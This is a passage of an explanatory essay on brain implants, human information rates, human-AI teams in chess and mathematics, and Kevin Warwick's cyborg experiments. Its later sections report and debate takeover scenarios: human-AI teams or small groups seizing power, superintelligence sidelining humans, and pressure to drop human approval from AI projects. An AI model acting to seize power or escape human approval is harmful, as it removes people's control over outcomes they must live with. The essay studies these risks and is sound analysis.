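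The scores also depend on the test. The 2026 paper *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a measure based on the size and distance of the targets, and ordinary mouse users scored only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. Brainfingers, which requires no surgery, stayed below 0.5 on the same test, which helps explain why Neuralink uses surgery. Because Nick's 10 came from a different test, it doesn't show that he is twice as fast as the mouse users.

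People using implants still produce language much more slowly than able-bodied people. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* reports a trial of another research device, in which two paralysed participants typed by attempting finger movements on a standard keyboard layout. Their speeds reached 22 words per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. That is about as accurate as able-bodied typing but much slower than an expert's 120 words per minute. Zheng and Meister cite a speech implant that reached 62 words per minute, and they give 160 as a comfortable pace for a lecture.

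### How Zheng and Meister arrive at 10 bits per second

Nick's score is close to the speed at which Zheng and Meister think humans do everything. They estimate the information rate of an activity by asking how many different things the person could have done in the time available, counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds no information.

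The game of Twenty Questions gives a rough estimate of the rate. If the guesser usually wins after 20 yes-or-no questions, the other player must have been choosing from about a million (2²⁰) things. That choice carries 20 bits of information and takes a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less.

The estimate for typing starts with an expert who hits ten keys a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so a letter carries only about one bit on average. Each press would carry about five bits if the dozens of keys on a keyboard were all equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down drastically when they have to type random characters.

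Musk could answer that this only measures finger speed. Zheng and Meister's best evidence against him comes from blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, in which competitors study a scrambled cube, put on a blindfold, and solve the cube from memory. In one record attempt, the studying took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second, while moving very little. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying as solving, whereas solving should take far longer if their hands were the bottleneck.

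| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words per minute | 10 letters, about 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Memorising a scrambled cube | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 digits, 1 bit each | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

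The senses take in information far faster than people act on it. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve passes on at most about 100 million bits per second, and the person acts on about ten. Zheng and Meister admit that nobody can explain such a large reduction.

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Their own survey puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and object recognition, over half a second, at 30 to 50. It puts listening to English at 13 but speech in 17 languages at 39, mainly because the underlying studies disagree about how predictable language is. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, which selects what a person attends to. Together,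 these estimates suggest a range of 3 to 50 bits per second, and even the top of that range is tiny by the standards of electronics.

A more serious weakness is that every one of these tasks has a correct answer. Researchers can't score a daydream or a half-formed plan this way, and such thoughts may contain more than anyone can report. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a biomedical engineer's assessment of the case for faster implants, Jiang (2026) leaves open the possibility of a quicker internal stream of plans or meanings. But nobody has measured one, and Musk's argument requires it to be hundreds or thousands of times quicker.

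### What a faster link would gain

Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more to say than one can express "the Musk illusion". A person could think any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and it feels as though they could think all of them, but they can only think one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that even with a link to a computer, Musk would communicate no faster than he could by telephone.

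Musk is right that typing slows people down. Most people type at about 50 words per minute, or 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. A perfect link might let them get words onto a screen three times as fast, but dictation already provides most of that gain without surgery. Typing is also often a small part of the work. Somebody who spends ten seconds deciding on an answer and two seconds typing it would save at most two seconds out of twelve.

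Better hardware doesn't change this. Paradromics reports that its device collected more than 200 bits per second in tests on sheep, over 10 times what Neuralink had demonstrated in people. That rate measures how much information the device can collect from a brain, not how much an animal or person has to express. Jiang separates these two quantities and adds a third between them, the information that software can extract from the recording. He expects large gains at first, as an implant bypasses damaged nerves and makes fewer errors, and much smaller ones once the user has to form and approve each new intention.

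Nick Bostrom made a related objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that sending more data into the brain would do little for thinking unless the parts of the brain that make sense of the data also improved. Those parts are nearly the whole brain, and a replacement for them would be an artificial general intelligence. He also thought people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant from devices outside their bodies. Zheng and Meister's figures support his first point, since the optic nerve already delivers far more data than anybody can use.

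Putting skills directly into the brain looks even harder. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's brain into a beginner's. The pianist's brain spent years adjusting to the pianist's own hands, muscles and hearing, so the copied pattern would work only if it also suited the beginner's. Stimulation might speed up practice, but it wouldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could add facts or abstract concepts, which would matter more for keeping up with AI.

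Even if an implant made a person five times as fast at everything, machines doubling in power every year, the rate Kurzweil assumes, would cancel out the gain in less than two and a half years. The person would then need another fivefold improvement, this time in the brain itself.

### Reading earlier signals, or adding tissue

Defenders of faster links can accept that thinking is slow and propose connecting to the brain before the slow part, as Angle does. He suggests that between the raw senses and the final decision there may be brain areas where a modest amount of data would produce a rich experience, or where a robot could pick up a planned movement while still feeling natural to the user.

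An AI system could also use signals that the person has not put into words. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, emotion, the brain's response to an error, and words a person is preparing to say. A writing assistant with access to these could detect that a sentence had annoyed its user before the user complained. Information might then flow from brain to machine much faster than 10 bits per second.

But most of this would be information about the person rather than their decisions. A word someone is preparing to say may be one of several candidates, and they may be about to reject it. Jiang argues that a signal becomes somebody's statement only when they recognise and approve it, and approval is slow. A company could skip that step and let the AI act on its best guess. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the subordinate (the AI) would be better informed, but the boss (the user) would learn nothing.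 The AI might serve its user better because it knew more about what they wanted, so their aims might match more closely, but the user would make a smaller share of the decisions.

Angle's other reply concerns experience. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, which a paralysed player could make by saying "left" or "right" to a robot, but that player would miss everything that makes the game fun. Zheng and Meister recommend spoken descriptions for blind people and voice commands for most paralysed people, and Angle answers that sighted people wouldn't swap their vision for a narrator. He is right about patients, and his point is a good reason to keep building implants with more electrodes. But it doesn't support Musk's argument, because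 a richer experience of basketball wouldn't help anyone follow what an AI was doing.

The more radical proposal is to enlarge the slow part by adding new tissue, living or electronic, that works like the brain's own. Adding neurons would not be enough. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the slowness to people pursuing one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would give them a huge advantage. One explanation they consider is that brains evolved to steer simple animals towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time.

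Evolution offers some evidence that a larger brain alone would not be enough to keep pace with machines. Jiang points out that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms run at similar frequencies. Larger brains did bring other abilities, so extra tissue might well make someone smarter but not faster. To keep up, an enlarged brain would probably have to run several lines of thought in parallel, and nobody knows how to build that or how the person would stay in control of them all.

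If it worked, the new tissue would do the thinking and the speed of the link would hardly matter. Musk's argument would then become Chalmers's, that people who want to match machines will have to give up their biological core. A wider connection to the existing brain, which Sam Altman's company Merge Labs also wants to build, would leave the old bottleneck in place.

### The biological bootloader

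Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a message Musk posted in August 2014, two years before he founded Neuralink, in which he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that runs when a computer is switched on, loads the operating system, hands over control, and then has nothing more to do. Musk's message was a warning at the time, and Neuralink looked like an attempt to keep it from coming true.

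In October 2026 Musk gave the phrase "biological bootloader" a more cheerful meaning. He said that serving as a bootloader for machine intelligence could count as success for humanity if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He still considered AI dangerous. Later that month he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that people were unlikely to keep control of machines a million times more intelligent than themselves. In a Chinese translation of the conversation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects such machines to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

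Musk still cares what happens to people. In an interview broadcast on 1 December, which Huxiu also published in Chinese, he repeated that humanity might be only a boot program but said he was on the human team. He recalled falling out with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to humans. He hopes superintelligence will look after people.

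A person can hold all these views at once, thinking that superintelligence would be a worthy successor while still wanting humans to survive alongside it. The views are much harder to reconcile with Neuralink's original purpose. Symbiosis was supposed to give people a continuing part in what AI did, whereas a boot loader's part ends when the main program starts. Musk told Isaacson that the remedy was to build AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation worth preserving. That would protect people equally well with or without implants. If machines do become a million times more intelligent than humans, people's safety will depend on how the machines regard them, and a faster link could at most help the machines understand what people want.

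## Human and AI teams in chess and mathematics

Millions of people already work closely with AI through ordinary screens and keyboards. They are cyborgs only in Clark's wide sense, but researchers can compare them with people and machines working alone. Nobody can yet do that for the mergers Kurzweil and Musk have in mind. Chess players ran the first comparisons of human and AI teams with people and machines working alone.

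### Chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in which each could consult a PC running chess software. The software caught tactical blunders, which left the players free to think about plans. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

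In 2005 the website Playchess held an online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They ran several chess programs at once, knew which one to trust in which kind of position, and made the programs look more deeply where it mattered. Kasparov later wrote that a weak player could beat a strong one by using the computer better.

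The programs kept improving. The best of them now have ratings above 3,500 on the Elo scale, while the best humans are at about 2,850. By the Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. With a gap of 650, that is about 2 points in 100 games. The figure is rough because programs and people mostly play in separate competitions. It also shows only what a human is worth alone, and in 2005 weak players had still been useful partners.

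People disagree about when teams of humans and AI stopped being useful in chess. *Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023), a post on the history and future of such teams, lists chess as a game in which the human contribution is now negligible or worse. One reader asked for evidence, pointing out that a person with a chess program can't be weaker than the program, since the person can always play the move it recommends. Someone replied that the fair comparison is between equal budgets, and that a team would probably gain more by spending the human's pay on extra hardware. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, nearly all top games end in draws, so if human partners still add something, it is rarely enough to win.

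### Cyborg periods

Kulveit and Hadshar expect other fields to follow the same course. In the "human period", people clearly outperform AI. In the "cyborg period", teams of humans and AI outperform both humans alone and AI alone. In the "AI period", AI does as well without people as with them. Each field moves at its own pace, and some may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period. Their 2023 post placed programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and high-level decisions in organisations still in the human period.

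A comment under the post suggests telling the periods apart by how someone should spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period it should all go on human labour, and in the AI period it should all go on AI. In the cyborg period some should go on each, even if either became ten times as expensive. This is a better test than asking whether a person is involved, because a person can be involved without improving anything.

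A person can also make the result worse. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Its human partner overrules it 20 times, correcting 8 of its 10 mistakes but also changing 12 right answers to wrong ones. The team's score is 90 + 8 − 12 = 86. The more accurate the AI is, the better its partner must be at recognizing when it is right to avoid lowering the score. If the AI gets 99 right, a partner who corrects its one mistake but also changes two right answers lowers the score to 98.

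### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an effect size of about −0.23. This means the gap was about 23% of the typical spread of scores, or about 2.3 points on a test where scores typically vary by 10 points.

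The results varied widely around this average, depending on the kind of task. Teams tended to do worse than the better partner alone when making decisions, and better when creating something, such as a text or an image. They also did better when the human was the stronger partner. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

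Most of these experiments used AI far weaker than today's, so their average result is a poor guide to how a current user and a current model would do together. But the finding about the stronger partner should worry anyone who hopes to keep pace with AI by teaming up with it, because AI is becoming the stronger partner at more and more tasks.

Newer medical studies are more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. A majority vote of three judges who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.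 A doctor can therefore improve a group of AI models even if the doctor is no better than they are. Pooling answers also means nobody has to decide when to overrule the machine, a decision that the teams in the older experiments seem to have got wrong.

Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, cites a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians raised their diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% by using AI for a second opinion, while keeping responsibility for the diagnosis. Whether the clinicians also improved on the AI depends on how accurate it would have been alone. If it would have scored 78%, the team did better than either would have separately, but if it would have scored 90%, patients would have been better off without the clinicians' input.

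### A mathematician and Claude

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula estimates the number of primes below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how far off the estimate can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

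Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI's 10,000 agents had found in September. The two had worked on the problem for a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

In *Cyborg Takeover*, Soundar and alkjash (2026) were surprised that Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis before OpenAI did. OpenAI has a professional mathematics team and had released 706 results at once in October. One website credits ChatGPT with about four times as many proofs as Claude. Alpöge seems to have been doing mathematics in his spare time.

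His announcement describes what each partner did. He had secretly planned to work on the hypothesis since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might matter. He steered the work towards combining two very different ideas that he and Claude had seen in a simplified version of the problem, then found the right setting for trying them on the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

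He gave one example of what impressed him. The proof derives from an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which settles a related question about counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov's method uses a function that is zero *m* times at every solution, in the sense that *x*² is zero twice at *x* = 0. A function of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. *N* solutions account for *N* × *m* of those zeros, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*.

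Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because detecting them requires differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead looked at chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link imitating a repeated zero. For a sum over the first *X* whole numbers, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links, or a thousand links for the first million numbers. Alpöge expected the suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

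The human chose the direction, and the AI then did much of the hardest work. This is what a cyborg period should look like. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, goes further in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, arguing that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. 听雨 (2026) reports in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* that some people online took the opposite view, saying that Claude had proved the hypothesis and Alpöge had merely started the process.

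Neither side can show that it is right, because nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question. Researchers would have to give the same model and computing power to several mathematicians, and also let the model work alone. Alpöge's statement is sincere, and he is the person best placed to know what he contributed, but his statement can't show what Claude would have tried without him.

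Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources and hasn't disclosed how much of them he used. He also had help from his rivals at OpenAI. The timeline in his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November. The best previous step towards the hypothesis also came from OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's machines may have made much of the progress towards the proof before Alpöge and Claude completed it in the last six weeks.

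A human working without AI may have been close behind the team in proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but says it has problems and is far from ready. If the proof turns out to be correct, the Riemann hypothesis will be weaker evidence that human-AI teams have surpassed mathematicians working without AI, though the team finished first.

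The finished proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it, and it passed. No human has read it through. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge directed the project, but like everyone else he relies on software to confirm that the proof is correct. Borretti (2026), in *Re: Riemann*, an essay written the day after the announcement, calls this sort of partnership a surrender, with Claude at the centre and people in the margins.

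### How much one slow partner costs

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" claimed that a brain has no useful place among fast machines. The arithmetic of mixed teams gives this claim some support. Suppose a fraction *h* of a task needs a human, and machines do the rest *k* times faster than before. If each part has to wait for the other, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

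1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a version of it in the 1960s to explain why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. If a job used to take 100 hours, and 5% of it still needs a human while machines do the rest 1,000 times faster, the human part takes 5 hours and the machine part just under 6 minutes. The total is about 5.1 hours, only about 20 times faster than before. Speeding up the machine part a million times instead of 1,000 would save less than 6 more minutes. A machine that could do the whole job 1,000 times faster would finish in 6 minutes, about 51 times as fast as the team.

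A brain implant would help only if it shortened the 5 hours, most of which would probably be spent thinking at the brain's slow rate.

The formula assumes that the machine can do the human's part. If it can't, removing the person leaves the job unfinished. But the machine may sometimes choose the right direction without help. If it succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts and each attempt takes 6 minutes, it needs 6/*p* minutes on average. It is therefore faster than the team whenever *p* is above about 2%.

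That calculation works only if the machine can tell when it has succeeded. In mathematics it can, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. A machine that makes 50 business plans in 5 hours has no such checker, so somebody has to decide which plans are good. roon's claim is therefore most convincing for mathematics and programming, and much less so for work in which the hard part is knowing whether the answer is right. Even in mathematics, the Riemann proof is a problem for roon's claim, because the human's choice of direction may have saved far more time than the human's involvement added.

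People can also arrange the work so that machines rarely wait for them. A manager who sets a goal on Monday and checks the results on Friday barely slows the machines down, but the machines make all the decisions in between. If competitors drop human approval from their own projects, a company that keeps it could be 51 times slower, and would have a strong reason to drop it too, whether or not the approval was doing any good. This pressure threatens people's authority as well as their usefulness, because a person can have an excellent reason to remain in charge, such as having to live with the outcome, without speeding anything up.

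### "Cyborg Takeover"

Kulveit and Hadshar thought cyborg periods might be short but decisive. People would have more power than ever, and a better idea of what advanced AI was like, while still being able to change course. They hoped people would use the time to make AI safer, but warned that the extra power could widen inequalities between humans.

In an essay they label "paranoid speculation", Soundar and alkjash argue that cyborgs, which they define as systems of humans and AI whose thinking is closely integrated, will probably become dangerously capable before AI alone does. They warn that such a team might seize power, and they consider the threat neglected. They also argue that measures designed to keep an AI system safe by itself are insufficient when it works in a team with humans.

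The general point about safeguards is plausible. Much safety research tries to ensure that an AI system has no harmful aims of its own and does what its users want. If a user has harmful aims, perfect obedience makes matters worse. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss benefits when a subordinate closely shares the boss's aims, but this may be terrible for everybody else.

The claim that teams will get there first rests heavily on the Riemann proof, which is weak evidence. It is a single case, and it drew on an unknown amount of computing power and several weeks' worth of OpenAI's results. It also comes from the field best suited to AI. Marcus stresses that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics, and that biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. A group trying to seize a country could not formally verify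 its plan either.

Seizing power is hard for other reasons too. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force, and that hard power is much more difficult to take than many people suggest. He is writing about AI acting on its own. Some of the obstacles would be lower for a team, since its human members might already hold office or run a company. But most would remain, and the team would still need soldiers and officials to go along with it, or some way to do without them.

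The threat is also less neglected than the essay implies. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) had already described how a small group controlling superhuman AI could use it to take over a country, and had compared the danger in importance to a takeover by AI itself. In their scenario the AI is superhuman and the group only gives the orders, whereas Soundar and alkjash are worried about an earlier stage, when the AI still needs the humans' abilities. Many precautions against small groups gaining exclusive control would apply to both.

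A more optimistic reading of the Riemann proof also fits their argument well. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, because people have time to use its research abilities while it still depends on them. But if AI can do brilliant research and still needs a person to act on it, that person's intentions matter a great deal. AI's dependence on people makes this period safer from rogue machines, but it also increases the danger from a malicious human partner.

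The people in these teams have entirely biological brains, so a takeover by one team would set people with privileged access to AI against people without it, with no surgical difference between them. Resentment of people with such access has already appeared on a small scale. Some comments on Alpöge's announcement attacked him for helping AI to overturn his own discipline, and he said publicly that he had received a death threat.

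How long human-AI teams would remain a danger depends on how soon AI can do as well without human partners. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, teams may remain the most capable actors for only a few years or less, after which the main worry would be AI alone. A pause in AI research would postpone that, but Soundar and alkjash point out that teams could keep improving during the pause as more people adopted existing models and learned to work with them through better interfaces. The winners of the 2005 chess tournament, for example, had no better programs than their rivals but used them more effectively.

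## Kevin Warwick's implants and his claim that cyborgs would ignore human wishes

The people in a human-AI team still have ordinary human brains, so they use their power with human motives. Kevin Warwick, the British professor who connected the nerves of his forearm to a computer, expects motives to change once part of the brain is a machine. He predicts that people with such brains would ignore what biological humans wanted. He would still like to become such a person, and has had two devices implanted in his left arm as steps toward that.

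### The tag and the electrodes

On 24 August 1998 a doctor made a hole in Warwick's upper arm, inserted a glass capsule 22 mm long, and closed the cut with a couple of stitches. The capsule contained a radio frequency identification tag, which works much like the chip in a contactless bank card. The tag had no battery, but when Warwick passed a coil of wire carrying a current, its antenna picked up enough power to transmit a number that identified him to the computer in his building at the University of Reading. The computer then opened doors, switched on lights and greeted him by name, as he recalls in *Upgrading Humans via Implants*, his 2008 overview of the research.

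Writing on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society, Colton (2000) pointed out in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have had the same effect. In Boran's *Where man and machine will meet*, Warwick answers that the point was to send signals from inside the body, and that signals such as a person's heart rate could set off a response. But his tag sent the same number whatever his body was doing. Warwick soon came to regard the tag as part of himself, but it had no effect on his thinking.

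The second operation, on 14 March 2002, was more serious. Surgeons in Oxford spent two hours putting an array of 100 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long, into the median nerve just below his left wrist. This nerve carries commands from the brain to some of the hand's muscles and sensations from the fingers to the brain, so a computer connected to it could pick up the commands and add sensations. Only 22 wires ran from the array, according to *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002), so the computer could use only a fraction of the electrodes at a time. The array stayed in for 96 days, until the connection through his skin began to wear out. It caused no infection and no measurable lasting harm.

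In one trial, Warwick wore a baseball cap fitted with ultrasonic sensors like those that help drivers park. A computer converted the distance to nearby objects into pulses of current in his nerve. He received no pulses when nothing was nearby. As an object approached, the pulse rate rose linearly until the object was 30 cm away, then stayed at its maximum. For example, if the sensors had a range of 230 cm and the maximum was 20 pulses a second, an object 130 cm away would produce 10 pulses a second.

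Warwick took about six weeks to learn to recognise pulses reliably, but only five or six minutes to learn to use the new sense. He could then walk blindfolded around a cluttered laboratory, though more slowly than usual. He writes that the pulses didn't feel like touch, and that he was frightened when an object suddenly came close. This is his most impressive result, because it suggests that an adult brain can learn to use a kind of information it has never received before. But the new sense only extended his perception, and didn't help him to remember or reason.

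Another trial used a robot hand. When Warwick moved his own hand, the electrodes picked up the nerve signals and a computer used them to move the robot's fingers. Sensors in its fingertips sent pulses back to his nerve, with more pulses for a tighter grip. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003) report in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* that he could grip an object with suitable force while blindfolded. He also controlled the hand over the internet from New York while it was in Reading, and felt what it was gripping. The brain has already decided what the hand should do by the time a command reaches the wrist, so the robot had no part in that decision.

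The last major trial took place on 10 June 2002, after Warwick's wife, Irena, had received electrodes in her own arm. When she moved her hand three times, he felt three pulses. *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (Tucker, 2014) quotes Warwick's description of this as the first purely electronic communication "from brain to brain". Giulio Ruffini, who worked on a later experiment, disagrees because the signals travelled through nerves in the arm and the hand was an intermediary. *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe* (Otto, 2008), a reply to Warwick's overview, calls the exchange "a kind of rudimentary Morse code". Otto notes that the two directions of the link worked several minutes apart, and that Warwick shouted "Yes!" at each pulse although he couldn't be sure that Irena was moving her hand.

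If each movement took a second, the link carried about one bit per second, a tenth of the rate Zheng and Meister give for an expert typist. Warwick claims less in his technical paper than in his interviews. In *Thought communication and control* (2004), Warwick, Gasson and colleagues describe the experiment as only a first step and say that communicating thoughts would require implants in the central nervous system.

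Ruffini's team later did connect brains, without surgery. A volunteer in India concentrated on moving an object on a screen vertically or horizontally, and a computer turned the electrical activity at his scalp into ones and zeros. In France, magnetic pulses to the back of the head made blindfolded recipients see flashes of light. The team sent the words "hola" and "ciao" this way. Both experiments depended on a simple code, as a telegraph does, and neither let one person experience another's thoughts.

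### Four ways of joining people to technology

Warwick's *Homo Technologicus* (2016) sorts the ways of combining people with technology into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Effect, according to Warwick |
|---|---|---|
| Technology outside the body | Glasses, a phone, a fighter pilot's helmet | The person's mind stays human |
| Implants outside the nervous system | The 1998 tag, magnets in the fingertips | New physical abilities, but the same mind |
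| Neural implants for therapy | Brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, cursor control for paralysed people | Treatment of an illness or injury |
| Neural implants for enhancement | The 2002 electrodes, a future brain linked to a computer | A different kind of mind, with abilities beyond the human range |

Warwick's argument applies only to neural implants for enhancement, because it is about beings that both think differently from humans and are far more capable. Someone with a tag in their arm can open doors without a key but thinks as before. Therapeutic implants can change how a brain works, but their purpose is to restore something patients have lost. Neuralink's implants are therapeutic for now.

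Warwick admits that a change of software could turn therapy into enhancement. A stimulator that treats depression by producing good feelings could also produce them as a reward, or produce bad feelings as a punishment. He also points out that a paralysed person who moves a cursor with neural signals alone can do something no ordinary human can.

The position of an implant is also a poor guide to how much it changes the mind. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, has a camera attached to his skull that turns colours into vibrations. With long practice, as his brain has adjusted, he has learned to distinguish up to 360 hues. Warwick classes this device as an implant outside the nervous system and his own electrodes as a neural enhancement. Yet Harbisson's permanent colour sense has probably changed his experience of the world more than three months of electrodes changed Warwick's.

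### The cow in the room

Warwick warned in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003) that cyborgs might act against the interests of humanity. He explains why in *Homo Technologicus*, arguing that when a brain is part human and part machine, its thoughts have "a different foundation". The cyborg would keep some links to its human background, but its values would relate to its own life, in which biological humans might not matter much. It would also be far more powerful intellectually. Warwick finds it hard to imagine such a being giving up its powers or listening to the "trivial utterances" of ordinary people.

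Warwick compares an ordinary human to a cow that enters a room full of people and moos. Nobody would suggest doing what the cow wants. The people would ignore the noise, take the cow away, and kill it soon afterwards. He expects the same to happen to a human who walks into a room full of cyborgs and says "I don't like what you're doing". In Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, he says that speech would seem like "silly human noises" to people who communicate by thought.

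If cyborgs ignored everything biological humans said, humans would lose practical authority but might otherwise live much as before. Cyborgs would need a further motive to kill them. People also ignore pigeons, and mostly leave them alone. They kill cows for beef and leather, but Warwick doesn't explain what cyborgs would gain by killing humans.

Cerqui and Warwick (2008) offer a more plausible motive in *Re-Designing Humankind*. They ask readers to imagine belonging to a new breed of cyborgs or intelligent machines that large numbers of humans, angry at losing their position, are trying to destroy. Letting those humans have any power would then be dangerous. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist who studied Warwick's work, disagrees with him about where it should lead.

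This is an argument from self-defence, and it would apply even if both sides had the same kind of brain. It gives cyborgs much less reason to harm humans who pose no threat. But Cerqui and Warwick point out that people have shot apes, caged them and destroyed their habitat, even though apes have never been much of a threat.

### From the wrist to a superior mind

Warwick lists six things that a person with a computer-linked brain might be able to do: calculate rapidly, consult the internet, have memories of things they never experienced, sense things like ultrasound, understand more than three dimensions, and communicate by thought. His experiments covered sensing ultrasound and a very simple form of communication. Otto can't see how either leads to a better memory or to thinking in many dimensions. He accepts that the research may help stroke patients, amputees and blind people, but objects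 to the gap between the "rather mundane results" and the predictions Warwick attaches to them.

The experiment involved a nerve in Warwick's wrist, so it could hardly have tested the rest of the list. None of the trials measured his memory, mathematical ability or moral views, and his brain remained entirely biological. The results are therefore weak evidence either way about whether a future brain implant could do what he expects.

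Like Bostrom, the philosopher Neil Levy doubts that the extra powers would require surgery. In *Cyborgs-R-Us*, Levy (2004) asks why anyone would build infrared vision into their head when they could carry a pair of binoculars. Anyone with a phone already has two of the items on Warwick's list, fast calculation and internet access. Levy also thinks that instant access to facts would change less than people expect. Somebody who can call up a dictionary definition doesn't necessarily know how to use the word, because that skill takes practice.

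Warwick most values the power to communicate by thought. He considers speech slow and error-prone because it reduces a complex pattern of brain activity to simple sound waves. Levy replies that a thought may be confused and fragmentary until someone puts it into words, in which case a direct link would transmit the confusion.

Levy borrows an example from Clark about chimpanzees to show how symbols improve thinking. An untrained chimpanzee can tell whether two objects match. But only chimpanzees trained to use one token for "same" and another for "different" can compare two pairs and recognise, for example, that a pair of cups is like a pair of shoes because the objects in each pair match. With the tokens, the animal only has to notice that "same" goes with "same". If human language helps in a similar way, people who stopped using it would lose a tool for thinking. Warwick's cyborgs could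 avoid this by keeping language and adding the direct link, but it would then be less clear how far they had surpassed other people.

### Would a partly machine brain have different values?

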